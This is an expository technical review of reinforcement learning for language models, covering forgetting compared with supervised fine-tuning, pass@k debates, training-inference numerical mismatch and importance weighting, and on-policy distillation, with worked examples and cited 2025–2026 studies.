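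Training a network on a new task often damages what it learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under supervised fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote the solutions used for supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and chemistry.

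A higher learning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting, so one run of each method isn't enough to compare them. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics.

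Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the starting model. They studied this with a small network that had to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Any digit with the right parity counted as a correct label, so the network could label an image of a 4 as "0" or "4".

Suppose the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. If training raises every even label to 20%, the network is always right, and its KL divergence from the starting network is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$ nats. A network that perfectly copies training examples labeling every even digit "0" is also always right, but its KL divergence from the starting network is $-\log 0.18 \approx 1.7$ nats.

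In general, let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $S$ the set of correct answers to a prompt. Among all policies that always succeed, the nearest one is the starting policy restricted to $S$:

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(S)} \;\text{ for } y \in S, \qquad \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \pi_0(S).$$

We could sample from $q$ by drawing answers from the starting model and discarding the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the nearest successful policy that the model can represent. They caution that neural networks do not generally meet these conditions.

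They then tested whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting. The small network had also learned to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of this ability it lost in hundreds of runs with different methods and settings. Forgetting followed a single curve for all the methods when plotted against KL divergence on the digit task. The curve explained 96% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.96$), while measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

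(The best predictor averaged over the starting model's answers, while the KL penalty in training averages over the trained model's. The second version did almost as well on the digit task, at 93%.)

### Separating fresh samples from the rest of the method

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the current model's own answers, and it usually also makes wrong answers less probable. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the chemistry questions. One, 1–0 REINFORCE, samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers. Another, SimPO, a relative of DPO, trains on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

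| Source of the answers | Trains on correct answers only | Also makes wrong answers less probable |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Fixed data from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

So the protection came from the fresh samples, but it doesn't require a reinforcement learning algorithm. On the digit task, the researchers could calculate the label probabilities of the successful policy nearest the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from this "oracle" caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

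Nobody can list all the correct answers a language model could give, but we can still sample from $q$ by sampling answers from the starting model and keeping the correct ones. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve an arithmetic puzzle, then tested it on the other tasks and on competition mathematics and safety.

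Training on the starting model's answers did not prevent forgetting. The 1-billion-parameter Llama lost an average of 34.6 points on the other tasks after training on its own earlier answers to the knowledge questions. It lost 28.9 points after training on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers, and 0.3 with GRPO.

This is puzzling under the KL account, because in theory imitating those answers leads to the nearest successful policy. In practice, the model moved 39 nats from its start, compared with 4 for GRPO, probably because a few stored answers per prompt poorly represent the whole distribution, and repeated training on them teaches the model those particular texts. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well.

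Having the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts largely solved the problem. Supervised fine-tuning then matched or exceeded the usual accuracy on the new task, with mild forgetting or none, in tests on two Qwen models and two tasks. This is encouraging for training systems that cannot refresh their samples after every update.

Chen and colleagues were less convinced that KL divergence explains forgetting. Across their small models, methods and tasks, the two had a correlation of only 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A Qwen model that had moved 3 nats from its starting point lost 14 points on other tasks, while a Llama model that had moved 71 nats on the arithmetic puzzle lost nothing. These distances may be hard to compare because different tasks call for answers of different lengths. However, a small study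 in 2026 also found that the size of the drift did not predict forgetting. There is stronger evidence that fresh samples reduce forgetting than that KL divergence explains why.

### A rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven image-and-text tasks in sequence. After the last task, its accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain part of the gap.

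Lai and colleagues attribute the protection against forgetting to the updates that GRPO skips when every answer to a question gets the same score. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the reference answer even when the question is far too hard for it. In a June 2026 revision, they describe this explanation as empirically motivated and not formally proven.

The replies address an earlier version of their paper. Shenfeld and colleagues read it as crediting learning from wrong answers, which 1–0 REINFORCE doesn't do. Chen and colleagues read it as crediting a particular way of calculating advantages. They tested plain REINFORCE, which uses the raw reward. It also forgot far less than supervised fine-tuning, but it learned less than GRPO.

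These tests do not fully rule out the revised explanation, because plain REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 also makes no update when every answer is wrong. The runs on the starting model's own correct answers are stronger evidence against it, because that training set also excluded questions the model could not solve, and the model still forgot a great deal.

The KL penalty doesn't explain the protection against forgetting either. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their models without one, and the models still forgot little. Chen and colleagues trained with and without the penalty and found that it usually made little difference to forgetting. Lai and colleagues found the same, although without the penalty their training on later tasks became unstable and needed several restarts.

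Training on fresh samples does have drawbacks when the model starts far from the goal. Lai and colleagues' model began at 21.8% on questions about pathology images. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 62.2%, but GRPO raised it only to 41.3%. In a simple simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting once the target was far enough from the starting model.

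### When success is rare

Let $m$ be the average number of attempts that a model needs for its first correct answer, and $p$ its success rate. It always makes one attempt, and with probability $1-p$ it fails and has to start again. So

$$m = 1 + (1-p)\,m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{p} .$$

At a success rate of one in a million, GRPO with 16 answers per group would need about 62,500 groups on average to get one correct answer. If R1-Zero had spent all 5.3 million answers of its training run on such a problem without improving, about five would have been correct. At a success rate of zero, the problem gives no signal. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) calls this a fundamental limit of standard training with verifiable rewards.

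A model can still improve on a problem it has never solved. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its success rate is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the success rate rises to $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes this as the way reinforcement learning produces new abilities. The mechanism works only if the hard problem consists of steps that the model can practise elsewhere.

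### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether training had given reasoning models any new abilities. They used *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

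where the fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 4 correct answers out of 256, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@128 is about 94%. Averaged over many problems, pass@k at large $k$ shows how many the model can solve at all.

Suppose training greatly improves a model on one problem but eliminates its rare successes on another.

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
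|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models beat their base models with one attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could.

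They also checked whether the trained model's solutions were unusual for the base model. On two AIME problems, the solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical answers. This suggests that training mostly increased the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce, but two problems are a small sample.

Policy-gradient training can lose rare solutions because it reinforces answers in proportion to how often they appear. Suppose a model writes one correct answer 2% of the time and another 1% of the time, and each answer has its own parameter. If we follow the average policy gradient until 95% of answers are correct, the first answer has a probability of about 91% and the second about 4%. The first answer started out twice as likely as the second and is now more than 20 times as likely. In the successful policy closest to the starting model, it would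 still be twice as likely.

A KL penalty does little to protect rare answers, because removing an answer with a probability of 1% and rescaling the rest moves the policy by only 0.01 nats. When Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a Skywork-OR1 experiment in which the penalty held the model so close to its reference that its AIME score stopped improving.

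### Counting sound reasoning instead of right answers

A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore used CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

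They also proved that rewarding correct final answers can favour sound reasoning even when the reasoning itself isn't checked. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time, and the model produces each equally often, the average reward is 0.6. Sound reasoning then has an average advantage of +0.3 before division by the standard deviation, and faulty reasoning has −0.3. The theorem assumes that sound reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer. It shows why sound reasoning should become more common, but not that the model learns reasoning it never produced.

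Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that base models reach some correct answers by luck. They read the correct responses to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6. They found the same crossover in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The hand checks cover few problems, and Wen and colleagues' larger comparison depends on the judge model, which they checked by hand. Luck probably explains some of the base models' lead in mathematics, but it can hardly explain the programming results.

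### Longer training and problems gained or lost

Another reply is that most training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer and reported reasoning strategies that the base model did not find even with extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues note that they also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. A related paper, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes long runs in which scores levelled off or suddenly fell, which it addressed by resetting the optimiser and replacing the reference model. ProRL's gains also shrank after thousands of steps, and performance sometimes began to decline, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

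Work from 2026 tracks individual problems, because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) started with problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of these solvable, but the model also became unable to solve more and more of the problems it could previously solve. Training only on the hardest problems, where none of eight answers had been correct, raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

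These results contradict the strong claim that training never adds to what a model can solve within a given number of attempts. They don't show that the base model could never have found the new solutions. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the base model would solve some "unsolvable" problems if it tried again.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses mainly on losses, counting problems that the base model solved and the trained model did not. It also tests a method meant to protect rare successes. Most of that method's advantage came from retaining problems the base model could already solve. The evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

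The pattern may also differ for models that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures success while limiting both the number of attempts and the rounds of interaction. In one category of tasks, the trained model was slightly behind the starting model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but 4 points ahead with 64, the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result. The paper interprets this as new capability at any number of attempts, but a test with 64 attempts can't establish that.

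Training on a stronger model's solutions is a more direct way past the base model's limits. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model even when both had many attempts. But supervised fine-tuning caused the sharpest forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which also used solutions written by R1.

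## When the samples come from a slightly different model, 2025 to 2026

The policy gradient requires samples from the current model, but large training runs rarely have them. Long rollouts take time to generate, and the weights have often changed before the rollouts are used for training. Even with identical weights, the software that generates the rollouts computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them. Over thousands of tokens, these small differences can bias the updates, make them too noisy to be useful, or cause training to collapse.

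### Stale weights and mismatched software

In a batch of rollouts, some answers may be ten times as long as others. A system that waits for the longest one leaves many machines idle. In *asynchronous* training, some machines keep generating rollouts while others update the model, so a rollout may come from weights that are several updates old. Systems that wait still go off-policy if they make several updates from each batch, as PPO does.

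The software mismatch arises because generation runs on inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, while training runs on separate programs such as FSDP and Megatron. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders therefore get slightly different probabilities.

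The difference is usually tiny, but not always. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the inference engine's most likely next token was "that", while the training software, using the same weights, gave a 56% probability to a colon followed by a line break.

The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A rounding difference can change which experts a token goes through. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a token whose probability is 90% in one program and about 0.1% in the other.

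### Bias or noise

Suppose the training software assigns every token of a 10,000-token answer 1.001 times the probability that the inference engine assigned it. The whole answer is then $1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000$ times as probable. In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel, but the product can still be far from 1.

The importance ratio of the whole answer corrects for the mismatch exactly. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the answers, $\pi$ the policy in training, and $f(y)$ the contribution of answer $y$ to the gradient. Li and Liu (2025), in a series of blog posts on training collapse, give a short proof. An answer turns up in the samples with probability $\mu(y)$, and the weight $w(y) = \pi(y)/\mu(y)$ makes it count as much as it would under $\pi$:

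$$\sum_y \mu(y)\, w(y)\, f(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, f(y).$$

The correction has no bias, but its variance can grow exponentially with length. The ratio averages 1, so its variance depends on the average of its square. If each token's ratio varies independently by about 3%, its square averages 1.001. These averages multiply across tokens, so for a 10,000-token answer, the square of the whole answer's ratio averages about 22,000. It would then take roughly 22,000 of these answers to give as precise an estimate as one fresh answer.

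PPO and GRPO instead weight each token by its own ratio. This is much less noisy, but each state still counts as often as the old policy reached it. Suppose the model that solves 5 + 2 × 3 goes from starting with "6" in 60% of rollouts to 90%, so that starting with "7" falls from 40% to 10%. Both versions always write "21" after "7", so the ratio for "21" is 1, and it keeps four times its proper weight in the old samples. The ratio for the whole answer, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, gives the correct weight.

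To see how this bias can grow, let $\epsilon$ be the largest share of probability that the two policies place differently in any state. By step $t$, their state distributions can differ by up to $(t-1)\epsilon$, and their choices at that step can differ by another $\epsilon$. The error is the gap between the true change in expected reward and the change that the token-weighted objective predicts. For rewards between 0 and 1, step $t$ adds at most $4(t-1)\epsilon^2$ to the error, and adding up all $T$ steps gives the classical bound:

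$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; 2T(T-1)\,\epsilon^2 .$$

The square of the length appears for much the same reason as in the bound for imitation learning. If the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 nats at every token, the bound for 4,096 tokens is 1,677, which is useless when the reward can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues proved tighter bounds. The best of these gives 4.1 under further assumptions about the mismatch, which is still larger than the maximum reward. These bounds describe the worst case, and the real error may be far smaller.

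Li and Liu think the token-level bias is tolerable when it comes only from recent updates, because clipping keeps those updates small. They expect problems when software differences and changes in expert routing add to the bias.

### Truncation and whole-answer ratios

The simplest compromise is *truncation*, which caps large ratios. With a cap of 2, a token with a ratio of 900 counts as 2 tokens instead of 900. This adds some bias but removes most of the noise from extreme cases.

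PPO's clipping does not provide such a cap for wrong answers. If a numerical error gives a token a ratio of 50 and its advantage is −0.58, the unclipped term is −29 and the clipped term is about −0.7. PPO uses the smaller of the two, −29. In Li and colleagues' experiments, clipping made training less stable.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much noise a full token-level correction adds in a trained mixture-of-experts model. Their bound on the squared error was more than twenty times as large with the correction as without it, because of a few extreme tokens.

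They also object to using the same cap for every token. If $p$ is the training software's probability for a token and $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the factor by which its odds differ from the inference engine's, the ratio is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

A threefold difference in odds gives a ratio of 2 when $p$ is 50%, but only 1.02 when $p$ is 99%. A fixed cap of 1.5 would change only the first ratio, although the two programs' odds differ by the same factor for both tokens. Yu and colleagues therefore cap the difference in odds. Their method had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three models. It needed one adjustment, because for nearly certain tokens the difference allowed by the cap was smaller than the rounding error in the stored probabilities. Without the adjustment, average accuracy was 29.0% instead of 34.8%. The method still works token by token, so it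 doesn't correct the state distribution.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO, which gives every token in an answer the same ratio:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|} .$$

GSPO's weight is the geometric mean of the token ratios. For the answer that was 22,000 times as probable, it is only 1.001, so the variance stays small, but the weight is no longer the exact correction. For the three-token answer that starts with "7", the exact weight is 0.25 and GSPO's is 0.63.

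GSPO works mostly as a filter. It clips the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, taken as a geometric mean per token, at 0.9997 and 1.0004, so a good 10,000-token answer stops contributing once it is about 55 times as probable as before. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. After each update, about 10% of the experts that processed a given answer were different, and GRPO trained properly only when the model had to reuse the old ones. GSPO did not need this constraint, and Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

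Zheng and colleagues' experiments are more convincing than their argument. They say that a token ratio can't correct for the difference between the model that generated the samples and the model being trained, because there is only one sampled token for each state. But REINFORCE also has only one sample per state, and its errors average out over many rollouts.

A stricter filter rejects a whole answer if the mismatch at any token exceeds a limit. This kept training stable in Li and colleagues' tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, but it rejects long answers more often. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the filter keeps about 90% of 1,000-token answers but only about 37% of 10,000-token ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias and propose versions that adjust for length.

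### Runs that collapsed

In September 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four failed runs in the blog post *When Speed Kills Stability*. They were using GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools over several turns, with 1,024 rollouts per step. Each run learned steadily for a while, then its gradients suddenly became enormous and the model collapsed. The usual remedies didn't help. Some runs made only one update per batch, so stale samples could not explain their failure, and the researchers suspected the gap between the inference engine and the training software. (They later corrected parts of the post and limited its claims to what the runs supported.)

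Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation the same month by removing the gap. The first obstacle was that an inference engine can give different answers to the same request, even with random sampling switched off. A large Qwen model that was sent one request 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab traced the variation to server load, rather than to the usual explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The number of requests that a server processes together changes how it divides up its sums, which changes the rounding.

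The researchers rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of load, and all 1,000 answers became identical. They then made the training software's results match the inference engine's bit for bit and compared three reinforcement learning runs.

| Run | KL divergence between the two programs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Spiked when the reward fell | Collapsed partway through |
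| Importance weighting | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Rose smoothly |
| Exact agreement | 0 | Rose smoothly |

Exact agreement makes generation slower. In a separate test of generation alone, the standard engine took 26 seconds and the improved deterministic version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* runs a more thorough test using VeXact, an inference engine that matches the training software exactly. Its first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, which avoided stale samples and clipping. With the standard engine, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until step 280, then its reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534. Only the engine differed, which is strong evidence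 that small numerical differences can ruin a run by themselves.

The same study shows why GRPO's clipping doesn't prevent this. The old probability in the importance ratio can come from either the training software or the inference engine. If the training software recalculates it, every ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, however large the mismatch, so clipping has no effect on that update. In a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward with this version eventually fell to almost zero. If the inference engine supplies the old probability, the ratio includes the mismatch, but training still adjusts the training software's probabilities, and those adjustments may not carry over to the engine that writes the answers. The reward with this version fell to about 0.4, while with VeXact it stayed near 0.93. Truncating token ratios and also rejecting badly mismatched answers came close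 to VeXact's results.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the size of the mismatch depends on where training has taken the weights, rather than being a fixed amount of rounding noise. It also finds that smaller updates suppress the mismatch, so it recommends a learning rate schedule. These findings are compatible with the VeXact results. Numerical differences may start the problem, and large updates may then move the model to weights where the two programs' outputs differ more.

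Another partial fix is to use the same numerical precision in both programs. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that training at 16 bits while generating at 8 bits caused larger discrepancies in larger mixture-of-experts models, and that using 8 bits for both removed the part of the discrepancy due to precision. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) points out that the programs' low-level operations and how they divide work among machines matter just as much.

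### How much delay is tolerable

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, argue that methods like GRPO don't need fresh samples in principle. Their derivation starts from the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ for leaving the current policy $\pi_t$. For any two answers to the same prompt, that policy $\pi$ satisfies

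$$r_1 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} \;=\; r_2 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)} .$$

The equation holds whoever wrote the answers. We can therefore train a policy to satisfy it by penalising the squared difference between the two sides over all pairs in a group. At the start, the policy is still $\pi_t$ and both logarithms are zero, so the first gradient step is proportional to

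$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

This is REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline, and nothing in the derivation requires the answers to come from the current policy.

A sensible first step doesn't guarantee a good destination, as Yao and colleagues show with three possible answers.

| Answer | Reward | Share of the samples | Reward minus average | Push on the answer |
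|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30% | −0.58 | −0.174 |
| B | 0.8 | 60% | +0.22 | +0.132 |
| C | 1 | 10% | +0.42 | +0.042 |

If the samples never change, B gets the strongest push at every step, and the policy settles on B although C is better. With fresh samples, the average reward rises as A disappears. Once the average passes 0.8, B's advantage becomes negative and the policy moves towards C.

Yao and colleagues updated the generating copy only every 16 steps and added a delay of eight steps between generation and training. GRPO still worked under these conditions on school-level mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing the importance ratios made almost no difference, but removing the clipping made training collapse. A much wider clipping range sped up learning without making it unstable, except when all the data came from the starting model. They conclude that limiting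 the size of the updates matters more than correcting for which model generated the samples.

This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that DPO on mathematics tolerated samples up to 100 updates old. But Yao and colleagues do not guarantee convergence, and these results are weak evidence about long answers or numerical mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* cites work by Marek and Ryabinin (2026) in which remedies for stale samples, such as clipping, failed under numerical mismatch. An asynchronous system has both stale samples and numerical mismatch, and may need a separate remedy for each.

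### What "current policy" means in 2026

In a large run, the same weights can give different probabilities in the training software and the inference engine. The run therefore involves three policies: the latest weights in the training software, the older weights in the training software, and the older weights in the inference engine, which generated the rollouts. Training is strictly on-policy only if all three give the same probabilities. Developers often call training on-policy when the weights are the same or only slightly old, even if the two programs give different probabilities.

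*Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues that the inference engine's version of the model should count as the real policy, because it is the one users will get. On this view, a higher reward under the training software's probabilities matters little unless the deployed model also improves. Judging how close a run is to on-policy training therefore requires knowing how old the samples are, how much the two programs' probabilities differ, and what correction the developers apply.

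## How much one score can teach, and denser signals on the model's own attempts, 2025 to 2026

Even when every sample comes from the right policy, a right-or-wrong score gives no more feedback on an attempt of ten thousand tokens than on one of ten. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in October 2025 that reinforcement learning amounts to sucking supervision through a straw. Information theory gives a way to measure how limited that supervision is.

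### Bits per rollout

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, learning whether one attempt succeeded yields on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \;\text{ bits.}$$

| Success rate | Bits per rollout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 |

A pass/fail score provides at most one bit of information on average, when success and failure are equally likely. On a very hard problem, nearly every attempt fails as expected, so most scores provide little information.

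Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) used this argument to predict how many parameters reinforcement learning needs to train. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 MATH problems, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. The smallest possible add-on, with rank 1, has about 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied at most two-thirds of a megabyte. The lab predicts that a low-rank add-on could reproduce that run too.

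The result matches the prediction, but it doesn't prove that the number of bits is the reason. Reinforcement learning also tends to keep the model close to where it started, and a small change may need few parameters however much information went into finding it.

The lab also estimates that reinforcement learning on answers of thousands of tokens gets about a thousandth as much information per token as supervised learning. This estimate compares upper limits, and supervised learning also gets almost no information from a token that the model could already predict.

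### Why a few bits can be enough

The coin-flip model, in which one of 10,000 random tokens decides the reward, shows how far actual training can fall short of the information limit. There are 20,000 possible rules, since any token could be the decisive one and the rewarded value could be 0 or 1. Each reward rules out about half of the remaining wrong rules, so a learner that kept all its rollouts and compared them would find the right rule after about 20 rollouts, with 98% certainty. REINFORCE needs about 10,000 rollouts just to make the signal as large as the noise. It gets the same one bit per rollout but spreads it over every token, so most of the inefficiency here comes from the update rather than from the limited information in the reward.

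Bits also differ in how much they help with the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, argues that pretraining supplies information about every token, most of which has little to do with solving any particular problem, while a reward for the answer concerns only whether the problem was solved. The post suggests that this is how reinforcement learning can bring large gains in as few as ten updates when the model is already close to succeeding, though a few bits could not teach it a language from scratch.

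Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers for each pass of supervised training on its own successes, which largely closed the gap with reinforcement learning. The post's assumption that repeated supervised training of this kind does worse is therefore doubtful.

The average in the table above also doesn't show how informative a rare success is. At a 1% success rate, a failure yields 0.014 bits and a success yields 6.6. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) collects replies to the bit-counting argument, including Rishabh Agarwal's point that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the model more than confirming a common one. Susan Zhang replied that the limit applies to training with a single right-or-wrong score per answer, and that rewards for intermediate steps or tokens can carry information in proportion to the answer's length. Such rewards can come from step graders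 or a stronger language model.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

Thinking Machines describe a procedure that needs few changes to an ordinary reinforcement learning program.

1. The student, the model in training, writes a rollout. The software records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the rollout in a single pass and computes the probability that it would have given to each of the same tokens.
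3. The difference between the two log-probabilities becomes the token's advantage.
4. An ordinary policy-gradient update uses these advantages.

With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Its average over the tokens the student might write in state $s_t$ is minus the *reverse KL divergence*,

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T\big)(s_t) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_T(a \mid s_t)} .$$

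"Reverse" means the average is weighted by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Suppose our model works on 5 + 2 × 3, and the teacher grading its work nearly always multiplies first.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" at the start | 60% | 99% | +0.50 |
| "7" at the start | 40% | 1% | −3.69 |
| "21" after "7" | 100% | 98% | −0.02 |

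A single rollout is enough to assign nearly all the blame to "7". Thinking Machines show the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken passages, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

Each token's advantage does not depend on later tokens. An exact gradient of the divergence over the whole response would also penalize "7" for any later disagreement it led to, but Thinking Machines found that including this effect brought no improvement. Leaving it out lets training use unfinished rollouts, which saves a lot of computation.

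The teacher can grade only what the student writes, so it cannot help with solutions the student almost never tries. Developers therefore often start by fine-tuning the student on text written by a stronger model.

### Copying a strategy and finding one

The Qwen team at Alibaba compared both methods on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a stronger model's answers. Thinking Machines cites the figures from the team's technical report, including scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

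| Training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

Thinking Machines then ran a more controlled test. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used the result as the teacher when distilling into a student, a fresh copy of the same base model. The student reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. They estimated that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer updates. The reduction in computation was larger, at 50 to 100 times, because distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches. In another run, they trained the student on a single problem, which asked for the value of a limit. After 5,120 graded attempts at it, the student roughly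 matched the teacher's AIME score.

But the teacher existed only because reinforcement learning had already found the strategy. The test measures how much training it takes to copy that strategy and leaves out the training needed to discover it. It also covers the easiest case, where student and teacher share an architecture and a starting point. Thinking Machines make much the same point, comparing reinforcement learning to research and distillation to teaching the result.

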